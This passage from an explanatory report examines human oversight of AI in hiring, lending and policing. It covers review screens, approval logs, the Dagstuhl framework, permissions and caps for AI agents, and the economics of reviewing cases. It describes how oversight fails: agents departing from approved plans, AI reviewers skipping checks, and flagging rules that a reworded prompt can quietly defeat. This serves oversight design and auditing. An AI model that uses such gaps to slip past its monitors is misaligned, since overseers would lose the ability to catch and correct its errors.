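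However, the EDPS cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a system, and notes that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look legitimate. A busy recruiter may read "low evidence of teamwork" as a finding and not open the candidate's answer to check it. Showing the passages the tool based its score on next to the full answer would be safer, because the recruiter could check the score at a glance.

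The order in which a reviewer sees the answers and the label also matters, because someone who has already seen a red label may read the answers looking for faults. The EDPS suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before the system's output appears, at least where the task is not urgent. But a recruiter who did this for all 9,000 applications would be doing the work that the company hoped the tool would save. One compromise is to withhold the score and colour until the recruiter has saved her view, but only for a random tenth of applications and all those near the cut-off. An auditor could check this by comparing when she saved her view with when the score appeared.

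Six recruiters who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews would need five weeks to review all 9,000 applications at six minutes each. If the company gives them one week, they have 72 seconds per application. The ICO expects a manageable caseload and enough staff to give each task appropriate time, but it doesn't set a figure. An auditor can check this from the rota, as at the bank.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the system tended to grade wrongly.

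The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better screens and did not establish which approach catches the most errors. They still point to a conflict for the company, because the approach reviewers preferred would leave many rejections without a human decision. Participants also wanted to understand their role clearly, see how the AI system reached its results, contribute meaningfully to the work and have contact with other reviewers. Better software can help with all of these, but it cannot increase the time reviewers have for each case from 72 seconds to six minutes. The company must hire more recruiters, attract fewer applications or admit that it automates some rejections. How many cases are worth reviewing depends on how serious the errors are and how much reviewers' time costs.

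### Making disagreement safe

Many review screens make agreement easier than disagreement. If a recruiter needs one click to accept the AI's rejection of an applicant but must write a paragraph to override it, she has a reason to accept it whenever the case is close. The company can remove that difference by asking for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

Managers can discourage recruiters from overriding a scoring tool without forbidding it, for example by praising whoever clears the most applications. The company should judge recruiters on the quality of a sample of their decisions, including those where they accepted a wrong score. Otherwise recruiters risk blame only when they override the tool. An auditor would ask for the performance targets, but would probably learn more by asking recruiters in private what happened to the last person who wrongly overrode the tool.

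Reviewers who have no real choice may also stop feeling responsible. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. A recruiter whose manager reverses her overrides might likewise stop feeling responsible for the rejections.

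The ICO expects organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, and to record what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. The quality of the reasons matters more than their number. "Led a volunteer team of twelve; tool scored leadership low" is more useful than "Disagree with score" because an auditor can check it against the application and developers can look for a possible fault in the tool.

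### What a log of approvals proves

At the end of the recruitment round, the company's log contains 8,600 rejections, each with a recruiter's name, a time and the word "approved". One recruiter read every application and agreed with the tool. Another clicked through the applications marked red while talking on the phone, and those entries look the same as the first recruiter's. The log is evidence that someone using each account pressed a button, but it is not evidence that either recruiter judged an application.

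Evidence of judgement has to cover more than presence. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she has the means to intervene and change what happens.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and reduce it.
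- **Self-control:** she is in charge of her own actions, which a person too tired to concentrate is not.
- **Fitting intentions:** she is willing to make the effort that her role requires.

The recruiter on the phone may meet the first two conditions and fail the last. How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the context, so a person may know enough to check one kind of output but not another. An approval log is evidence only of causal power, and weak evidence at that, because the recruiter may have had no option except to approve.

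The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, which requires that the operator be able to override the system when appropriate. This change draws attention to employers who punish overrides, but agency overlaps with causal power and leaves out fatigue, a serious problem for anyone reviewing hundreds of applications a day. The original list is therefore more useful to the company.

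A better log would record the circumstances of each decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum in June 2026, Thokozile Phiri asked whether an organisation could show six months later what a reviewer had seen, which version of the model had produced the recommendation and whether intervention was still possible. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and are lost unless the software records them then. These are practitioners' opinions, and Phiri promotes her own record-keeping framework, but Priem's point about timing is sound. If the tool's supplier updates the model in March, the company cannot find out in June what score a February applicant received unless it kept the score or the old model.

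For each rejection, the company could store the score and model version, which documents the recruiter opened and for how long, her initial opinion if she recorded one, her reason, and when the rejection email went out. The time of the email shows whether she could still have changed the result. The company should tell recruiters that it keeps these records, because they are also a form of surveillance.

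Even such a log is not proof, because a CV can stay open on a screen while nobody reads it. The company can get better evidence by testing its recruiters. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The EDPS describes a similar practice in X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the operator whether she caught them. If recruiters could not tell 20 invented applications from real ones and corrected the clearly wrong scores on 18 of them, that would be far better evidence of judgement than 8,600 approvals.

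### Samples, retraining and withdrawal

The company also has to check real decisions. A second recruiter might review a random 200 of the 8,600 rejections without seeing the score or her colleague's decision. The EDPS uses the term "four-eyes principle" for having two people examine the same case.

Suppose the second recruiter finds ten rejected applications that were better than the weakest ones the company accepted for interview. That is 5 per cent of the sample, or about 430 applicants if the rate holds for all rejections. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 800. Even 200 would be a poor result for a company that interviewed 400 people.

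Sampling can measure the quality of decisions but cannot replace them. The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has happened and does nothing for people whose cases are not in the sample. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The ICO expects a written plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and wants senior managers to see the results. An auditor should check that the company set the tolerance before it saw the results.

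If errors exceed the tolerance, the company has to retrain the tool, restrict it or withdraw it. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors of their own into a system's future decisions. If the company retrains the tool on its recruiters' overrides, for example, a recruiter who marks down applicants from certain universities would pass her prejudice on to the tool. Somebody should therefore review the overrides before developers use them as training data.

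Withdrawing the tool requires a fallback. The ICO lists one among its options, along with an agreed period for using it while developers fix the fault. Without a fallback, nobody will stop the tool mid-round, because 9,000 applicants would be waiting and the company would have no other way to assess them. An auditor could ask for the fallback plan, the names of the staff who would carry it out and the date of the last rehearsal.

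### The Dagstuhl framework

The steps so far mainly concern the recruiter and her immediate colleagues. A framework by Gaube and colleagues can be used to describe everyone else involved. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job to be done, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the task of reducing risk, any technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. Information flows from the task layer to the overseers, who monitor it, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary.

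The framework divides oversight into at least three kinds:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a recruiter rejects a wrong score.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns across many cases and leads to changes in the system, the task or the organisation. A technician might notice that scores for one group have fallen and retrain the model.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use applicants' complaints to order such retraining.

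The accompanying template has a box for each component and each stage of the process. Completed examples cover hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example concerns a tool that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets warnings about bad audio and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician compares scores between groups, compliance officers judge whether reported problems are matters of fairness, and either can stop the tool.

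This division of work corrects a weakness in the company's policy, whose promise that "a recruiter decides" covers individual mistakes at best. A recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot see that the tool marks down a whole group, and a technician who sees only averages cannot spot one applicant's excellent answer.

The example also shows how much a completed template can leave open. The hiring manager both uses the tool and oversees it, so she has to check her own work while also being responsible for filling posts quickly. The template identifies who is responsible but sets no escalation thresholds, so an auditor could not learn from it when anyone must act. Overseers are all expected to rely on their training and discretion, and to document their work by reporting to each other.

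Its developers present the template mainly as a way to find such gaps. They report that in the hiring case it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They filled in the examples themselves, so it is not yet known whether organisations that use the template catch more errors. That result matters under their own definition, which measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe.

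### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave. The table applies each assumption to the company's screening tool.

| Mistaken assumption | How it might mislead the company |
|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | The designers had school-leavers in mind, and a 45-year-old changes career |
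| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives an unusual application a score like any other |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | A red label affects how the recruiter reads the answers |
| A supervised decision is not automated | The recruiter confirms whatever the tool suggests |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Her manager expects her to follow the score |
| People and machines do better together | She defers to the tool where it is weak and overrides it where it is strong |
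| Operators have suitable means to override | Accepting takes one click and overriding takes six screens |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation makes a wrong score convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a system's faults | The company buys a poor tool because recruiters will check it |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has told recruiters when to disagree |
| Operators are able to do it | She is on her 300th application of the day |
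| Operators have fitting intentions | She wants a quick shortlist more than a fair one |

The assumption that oversight can make up for a system's faults is probably the most expensive, because it affects what the company buys. A recruiter cannot correct for a score that measures nothing relevant to the job. The EDPS argues that organisations should test systems thoroughly before deployment and reject some outright, such as tools that claim to recognise applicants' emotions.

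The EDPS recommends training operators on real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. It also describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight, for instance by limiting how long an overseer serves and by involving several people in decisions. The hiring example from Dagstuhl is a reason for caution about involving several people, because two reviewers may each assume that the other has read the file. The company can avoid this by having them judge separately and making one of them responsible for the result.

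Applicants can supply evidence the company does not have. A rejected applicant, for example, may be the only person who knows the tool misread her qualification. The EDPS recommends feedback forms, clear routes of appeal and anonymous reporting. When something goes wrong, it wants organisations to examine workload, procedures and design before they blame the person using the tool.

### When the system is an agent

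Suppose the company replaces its screening tool with an AI agent. The agent reads each application, looks up qualifications, writes to applicants about missing documents, pays for skills tests, books interviews and sends rejections. At eight actions per applicant, it takes 72,000 in one round, far too many for recruiters to approve one by one. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. People then exercise much of their authority by limiting what the agent can do.

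Permissions are the most basic limit. The agent's account could let it read applications and draft messages but not open staff records or delete files. Withholding access is much safer than instructing the agent not to use it, because the agent may misinterpret an instruction. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a mandatory gate that checks each consequential action against preset limits and requires a person to authorise a restart after a stop, though nobody has yet built or tested this design.

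Within those limits, the company can require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. Singapore's framework for agents recommends placing some checkpoints at such steps. The agent could rearrange a list or draft an email freely, but would need a recruiter's approval to send a rejection or make an offer. A delay can make an irreversible step reversible. If rejections go out only after 48 hours, a recruiter has time to withdraw them.

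Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. An agent that books interviews in order of score may fill all 400 places before a recruiter looks at the list, even though she could have cancelled any single booking. The company should therefore require approval when choices start to run out, say after the first 100 bookings. It would still have to decide the 8,600 rejections, because the promise in its policy applies to an agent's rejections as well as to scores.

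A spending cap limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has foreseen. The company might let the agent spend up to £50 on a skills test without asking. But 1,000 tests at £40 each would cost £40,000 without exceeding that cap, so the company also needs daily and total limits. Caps can also limit actions other than spending. If the agent can send no more than 200 messages a day, a faulty template will reach 200 applicants instead of 9,000 before someone has a chance to notice.

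Reviewing plans saves the most time. Before the round begins, the agent sets out which information it will use, how it will rank applicants and when it will ask for help. A senior recruiter then spends an afternoon reviewing the plan. She might notice that it penalises gaps in employment, which would be hard to spot in any single rejection. But like the bank's credit committee, she has approved a rule rather than a decision about any applicant.

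The agent may also depart from its plan. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that an agent can reach a correct answer by an incorrect path, so testing only the answer misses the fault. For example, an agent might shortlist a good candidate because it mistook her for someone with the same name. The company should have software compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and pause it when it uses a new source of information or a new criterion. Recruiters should also review some runs from the first action to the last.

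An auditor would ask for the approved plan, the record of what the agent did, and the history of changes to its permissions and caps, including who made each change. The limits are easier to test than whether a recruiter is paying attention, because the auditor can use a test copy of the agent's account to try to send a rejection without approval and see whether the system blocks it.

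## When human review is worth its cost

The time a recruiter or loan officer spends checking an AI system's output reduces the saving that led the employer to buy the system. Economic theory can help an organisation decide how much to check, between checking nothing and redoing all the work. It also explains why people who keep the final say often follow the system even when they are neither lazy nor careless.

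### Why rubber-stamping can be rational

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the difference between formal and real authority mathematically. A superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for good ones. The projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and at least one would be a disaster, so an uninformed superior will not pick one herself. If she investigates successfully, she chooses the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the subordinate knows the projects, he recommends his favourite, worth αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite serves her interests.

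If B is €100 and α is 0.8, an uninformed superior gets €80 on average by accepting the recommendation and nothing by rejecting it, so accepting is her best choice. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. Investigating could gain her at most another €20, or €5 if α were 0.95. The better the advice usually is, the less reason she has to check it. The subordinate then has real authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

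A loan officer who receives a credit model's recommendations is in much the same position as the superior. Overload makes her more likely to rubber-stamp them, because each file she investigates takes time from the others. Urgency has the same effect. In the model of superior and subordinate, the superior spends less time checking when a project will lose its value sooner, and she doesn't check at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

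Aghion and Tirole also find an advantage in overload, but it does not carry over to AI. When a superior is too busy to interfere, her subordinates have more reason to show initiative because they can expect their proposals to go through. In the model, it is therefore always best for a firm to give its managers somewhat more than they can supervise. Less supervision does not make a credit model perform better, so a bank that overloads its loan officers loses control without gaining any initiative.

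The model also covers arrangements between full control and full delegation. In one, a subordinate may act without asking, and the superior can stop him afterwards. Stopping him has a downside for her, so she does it only when the loss would be large. A human on the loop is in a similar position to the superior. A superior may also want a reputation for overruling people only "in important matters", which is an early version of the argument for reviewing only some AI decisions.

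All this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. One method they suggest is to count how often superiors overrule subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Override rates for AI systems need a similar correction. If developers retrain a credit model on officers' overrides, the officers will find less to override even though their judgement now influences more decisions.

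### Why a better AI can weaken the reviewer

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an organisation that gives the final decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI system finds the organisation's best option with probability A, at no extra cost. The person has probability h of learning what the options are worth, and raising h takes effort.

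If the person decides, she chooses her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise follows the AI system. The organisation's expected payoff is:

B[hα + (1 − h)A]

If the AI system decides, the organisation uses the person's knowledge only when the system has found nothing:

B[A + (1 − A)hα]

The second arrangement gives her little reason to stay informed. If the system finds the best option 90 per cent of the time, her knowledge can affect only one case in ten. Athey and colleagues say she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". She makes more effort when she has the final decision, because her knowledge then counts in every case. But she can also fall back on a good recommendation, so her effort still declines as the system improves.

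The table uses one of the paper's simple effort curves and invented values for the rest. B is 100, α is 0.8, and the officer gets half as much from the organisation's best option as she would from her own favourite.

| AI system finds the best option | Officer informed, if she decides | Officer informed, if the AI decides | Bank's payoff, if she decides | Bank's payoff, if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
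| No AI system | 100% | – | 80.0 | – |
| 60% of the time | 70% | 40% | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| 90% of the time | 55% | 10% | 84.5 | 90.8 |

With the 60 per cent system, the bank does worse than with no system, whether the officer or the system decides, because the officer investigates less and the system does not make up for it. With the 90 per cent system, the bank gains most by letting the system decide. The example favours the officer by assuming that she always learns everything she needs without AI. If she had been informed about only half her cases without AI, even the 60 per cent system would have been an improvement.

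An organisation may therefore prefer a weaker AI system than it could have. Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI. A "replacement" AI makes the decisions, and an "augmentation" AI advises a person who makes them. In both cases, the organisation wants the best system available. An "unreliable" AI also makes the decisions, but the organisation limits its quality so that the person keeps working. With an "antagonistic" AI, the person decides, and the organisation biases the system towards options she dislikes so that she makes an effort instead of relying on it.

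Deliberately degrading a credit model to keep loan officers attentive would be a bad idea because more applicants would be wrongly refused. The theoretical model omits this harm because it includes payoffs only for the organisation and its employee. Planting invented cases among the real ones, as X-ray screening does, could give officers the same reason to pay attention without harming anyone. The theoretical model also leaves out bonuses and performance reviews, which can motivate people. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

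*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related prediction on AI reviewers, which checked financial figures in briefs drafted by another AI model. In almost every review, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and reviewers switched between the two near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. They missed errors because they looked up fewer figures. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. People may behave differently, for example by skimming everything, but the experiment shows that a reviewer can stop checking for reasons other than fatigue or boredom.

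### The value of reviewing one case

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- **L** is the loss from one wrong decision.
- **e** is the AI system's error rate.
- **d** is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- **f** is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes.
- **c** is the cost of reviewing one case.

Without review, the expected loss per case is L·e. With review, the errors she misses remain, at a rate of e(1 − d), and she adds new ones at a rate of (1 − e)f. The bank also pays for her time. The expected loss is then L[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f] + c. Subtracting this from L·e gives the net value of reviewing a case:

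**L[e·d − (1 − e)·f] − c**

In an invented example, each error loses €400, review costs €5 per case, and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors (d) but changes 1 per cent of correct decisions to wrong ones (f). Realistic values of d and f have to come from experiments. If the AI system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the reviewer prevents errors in 3 per cent of cases and introduces them in 0.95 per cent. This net reduction in errors saves €8.20 per case, or €3.20 after the cost of review.

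If the system's error rate falls to 1 per cent, the same reviewer prevents errors in 0.6 per cent of cases and introduces them in 0.99 per cent. Review now loses €6.56 per case. Even if her time were free, the bank would lose €1.56 per case, because she introduces more errors than she prevents. With this reviewer, free review is harmful when the error rate is below f/(d + f), or about 1.6 per cent. At €5 a case, review pays only when the error rate is above about 3.7 per cent.

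Many policies send the most serious decisions to a person, but if a review adds more errors than it removes, higher stakes increase the loss. If each error cost €4,000 instead of €400, review at a 1 per cent error rate would lose €20.60 per case. The bank would first have to improve the reviewer's judgement, for example with better information or more time. This conclusion changes if the two kinds of mistake differ in seriousness. If wrongly changing a decision costs only €100 and leaving a wrong one costs €400, review does some good even at a 1 per cent error rate, but not enough to cover its €5 cost.

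The result also depends on whose loss the bank counts. A wrongful refusal may cost an applicant €400 and the bank €50 in lost profit. If the bank counts only its own loss, it would calculate that review loses almost €4 per case at a 5 per cent error rate, and would drop a check that benefits the bank and its applicants taken together. ISO/IEC 42001 would not prevent this, because the bank sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

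*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. Review is worthwhile if the probability that a field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. Because losses, costs and reviewers differ between fields, no single confidence threshold is best for all of them. The formula with d and f is more useful in one respect, because it separates the errors a reviewer misses from those she adds, and the two call for different remedies.

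It also shows how the effect that Athey and colleagues describe could make a better AI system produce worse decisions. With an error rate of 5 per cent, 10,000 cases contain 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 300 and introduces 95 new ones, which leaves 295. Suppose the developers then reduce the error rate to 4 per cent, and the reviewer, who sees fewer errors, relaxes and catches only 40 per cent of them. She corrects 160 of 400 and introduces 96, which leaves 336. The bank ends up with 41 more errors than before, although its model is better and it pays for the same review.

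### Reviewing only the riskiest cases

An AI system's errors are seldom spread evenly across cases. Suppose the overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but the riskiest fifth of cases contains 80 per cent of the errors. One decision in five is wrong within that fifth, and reviewing a case gains €39.80. If only those cases are reviewed, the gain averaged over all cases is €7.96. The error rate in the other four-fifths is only 1.25 per cent, so reviewing them would do harm even if it were free.

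| Per 10,000 cases | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions left | Cost of review | Net gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 | €0 | €0 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 295 | €50,000 | €3.20 |
| Review the riskiest fifth | 2,000 | 276 | €10,000 | €7.96 |

In this example, a bank that reviews every decision as a precaution spends more and ends up with more wrong decisions than one that reviews selectively, because the officer changes some correct decisions in the safe group to wrong ones.

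The advantage of selective review depends on knowing which cases are risky. If the bank picked a fifth of the cases at random, it would gain only €0.64 per case. Selective review beats full review here only if the chosen fifth contains more than about 41 per cent of the errors. The bank can test this by checking random samples of both the chosen cases and the rest.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how well such a selection works. She had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with labels from human coders. She ran the model in eight configurations, which varied features such as the examples in the prompt and whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. Accuracy varied little, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. She then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging for human review any output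 with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9 per cent of outputs in one configuration and 41.0 per cent in another.

In the default configuration the rule worked fairly well. It flagged 36 per cent of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent overall. This implies that the flagged group contained roughly two-thirds of the errors. In the configuration that flagged 0.9 per cent, accuracy among the rest was almost the same as overall. A company that reworded a prompt could therefore lose nearly all its human review without changing its review policy. The scores were not true measures of confidence, since in some configurations the software may have read them before the model had settled on an answer. But an organisation that relied on such scores without testing them would have the same problem.

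Disagreement between AI systems is another possible trigger for review, but it misses errors that the systems share. For 191 questions (about 16 per cent) in Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label. Some of those human labels may be wrong, but a rule based on disagreement would not have sent any of these questions for review.

Selective review also has legal consequences. The bank's 8,000 unreviewed decisions are automated even if people review the other 2,000, so the bank needs an exception under the GDPR for them and can no longer promise that a person decides every case.

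### Staffing and queues

Thorough review of a large caseload requires many people. Reviewing 10,000 cases a day for six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which requires about 143 officers working seven hours a day. At 30 seconds each, the same cases take about 83 hours and require 12 officers. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth for six minutes each takes 200 hours and requires 29 officers.

The 30-second review costs only about €0.42 a case if six minutes cost €5. With the 5 per cent error rate and the same 1 per cent of spoiled decisions, it is worth its cost only if officers still catch at least 21 per cent of errors. If a bank hires 12 officers without measuring how many errors they catch, their reviews may make its decisions worse.

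Cases also arrive unevenly and have to wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) treats reviewers as a single team serving a queue. An AI system drafts each piece of work, a person reviews it, and some of the errors the reviewer misses come back later as rework. Longer reviews catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last, and some errors escape however long the review takes. The AI system may shorten the average time per case and still lengthen the queue, because a few very long cases delay the cases behind them.

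In an example using their formula, each case takes 10 minutes by hand. With AI, each case takes 3 minutes to review, but one in 20 comes back and needs another hour, so the average is 6 minutes. If cases arrive at random, at an average of five every 100 minutes, AI raises the average wait before work starts from 5 minutes to about 7.4. If nine arrive, the manual team is close to overload, and AI cuts the wait from 45 minutes to about 20. AI therefore shortens the wait only for the busier team, although it reduces the average working time by four minutes per case for both.

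Bartolucci and Vivo also find that a longer queue makes it rational to review less. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, which in effect raises c. Reviewers respond by letting more moderately risky drafts through unchecked and spending less time on those they check. An organisation that measures how well people review in a quiet week will therefore overestimate how well they do in a busy one.

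AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the work, and if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the job by hand. The number of reviewers also does not grow with the number of drafts, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out about software teams. It recommends making each check easier, and describes research in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. Easier checks may be the most useful remedy, since a screen that lets an officer verify a payslip in ten seconds lowers c and probably raises d.

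### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each case as separate, but AI errors are often correlated. If a faulty data feed makes a credit model refuse everyone who has recently moved house, an officer who notices the first such refusal can prevent hundreds more, so her review is worth far more than the €400 calculated by the formula. But officers may also all miss similar errors for the same reason, and a reviewer with the same blind spot as the model won't catch any of them.

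Rare catastrophes are harder still to include. An AI agent that moves money might make a €500 million mistake once in ten million transactions. The average loss is €50 per transaction, ten times the cost of a review, so this risk alone would justify review if the reviewer had more than a 10 per cent chance of stopping the mistake. At 10,000 transactions a day, the mistake would happen about once in 1,000 days, so a year's records would probably not contain it, and a manager who estimated L from them would conclude that review was a waste of money. People are poor at watching for things that almost never happen, so even a 10 per cent chance may be optimistic, and a transaction limit would probably protect the bank better than a reviewer.

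The formula holds d fixed and so ignores changes in skill, but officers who stop deciding cases lose practice, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Selective review might slow this loss by giving officers the difficult cases. It might also distort their judgement, because someone who sees only doubtful applications may forget what a sound one looks like. Sending officers some ordinary cases would then be worthwhile as training, even where the formula gives reviewing those cases a negative value.

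An organisation could also spend the money for human review on something else, such as a better model. In one comparison in *Counting the Bandages*, having a weaker AI model write drafts and an AI review them cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model do the work alone, and took about three times as long. No errors got through either way. The comparison covered only 20 sets of documents and included no human reviewers, but a bank should still compare the cost and results of review with those of a better model before it hires 143 officers to check a mediocre credit model.

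### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A person may be worth including in a decision even if they don't make it more accurate. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want the person to play: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those affected, bearing responsibility, showing that somebody has done something about automation, slowing a process down, keeping a job, and dealing with the system's users. Judging whether a human reviewer is worth the cost requires knowing which of these roles the reviewer is meant to play.

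Dignity is the reason that fits the formula least. On one view, deciding something important about people from their data alone treats them as objects, and only another person's attention shows them respect. If that is right, a bank owes applicants a human decision even when its model is more accurate. At the 1 per cent error rate in the example, human decisions would add about 39 errors per 10,000 applicants. A few applicants would be wrongly decided so that all could be shown respect, and some might reasonably prefer the model. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more palatable, in which a person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or hearing an objection.

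Organisations can usually hear objections to their decisions (contestability) without having a person review every case. An applicant needs reasons she can dispute and somebody with the power to change the result. Human review after a complaint can provide this and costs much less than reviewing every case, but it only helps applicants who know they can complain and do so. Human involvement may also make a decision easier to accept. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them.

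Accountability can justify having a human make decisions, but only if that person has real authority. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person can fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise she may be a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame, or a "moral crumple zone", who takes it in place of the people who designed or bought the system. Their example is the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its captain had put a fault-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The indicator showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.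 *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating people for failures they could not control.

The delay caused by human review can also be a benefit, although the formula counts it as a cost. For example, requiring human approval of each trade would remove much of the advantage of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. But a compulsory waiting period would slow trading just as well, so delay alone is a weak reason to employ a reviewer.

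None of these reasons supports the 30-second check. A reviewer who clicks through without reading the file does nothing for the applicant's dignity and can neither explain the decision nor fairly answer for it. An organisation that keeps human reviewers for reasons other than accuracy therefore still has to pay for the time they need to read the file. It should also state its reason openly, because an auditor who measures only errors will recommend removing the reviewers.

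### Can review be meaningful and still save time?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that police forces cannot have both the productivity of general-purpose AI and meaningful human review. General-purpose AI means systems built on large language models, which attempt almost any task that can be described in words. Older police systems produced a score or a possible match from a database of faces. An officer did not have to repeat the calculation; she used her knowledge of the context to decide whether the result made sense.

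A language model that summarises the evidence in a case does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, she must either already know the right analysis, in which case she did not need the summary, or work it out herself, which is the work the force wanted to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that forces can gain the promised time only to the extent that they relax oversight, and they call the combination of time savings and oversight "incoherent".

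The argument is strongest for omissions. An officer can quickly check that a quotation appears in a witness's statement, but she has to read all the statements to discover that the summary left out a threat. The argument is weaker where work is much easier to check than to produce, as is often true of a calculation or a list of dates. Software developers can run automated tests, although Relins and Birks cite research in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. Whether review takes as long as the original work therefore depends on the task, and Bartolucci and Vivo's condition, that review and rework must take less time than manual work, is a better test than a general claim of incoherence.

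Selective review is a more serious challenge to the argument. Suppose an officer needs an hour to read the evidence and write a summary, and 50 minutes to check an AI summary properly. For 100 cases, writing the summaries takes 100 hours and checking every AI summary takes about 83, so full review saves only about 17 hours. Checking just the riskiest 20 takes about 17 hours. The force then saves about 83 hours, mostly on the cases it doesn't check, and still reviews the riskiest ones properly. Relins and Birks are right that no single summary offers both a large saving and meaningful review, but a force doesn't have to choose between them for its whole caseload.

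Some critics doubt that anyone can sort cases by their stakes or risk of error. A summary of a minor incident may seem routine, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child is at risk. The stakes depend on who reads the document later, which nobody may know when the AI writes it. Many small uses can also add up if every officer's knowledge of a case comes from AI summaries. Sorting by risk of error also requires an estimate of the error rate, which these critics think nobody can measure for open-ended text because there is no agreed standard of correctness.

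This last objection goes too far in treating any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task. Yorke gave such a model a fixed task and measured its accuracy, and a bank could do the same for a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank could then estimate e in each risk group, give officers enough time for the worst group and keep most of the saving. The objection is sound for free-text summaries that may be passed anywhere in a police force, where L and e are both unknown.

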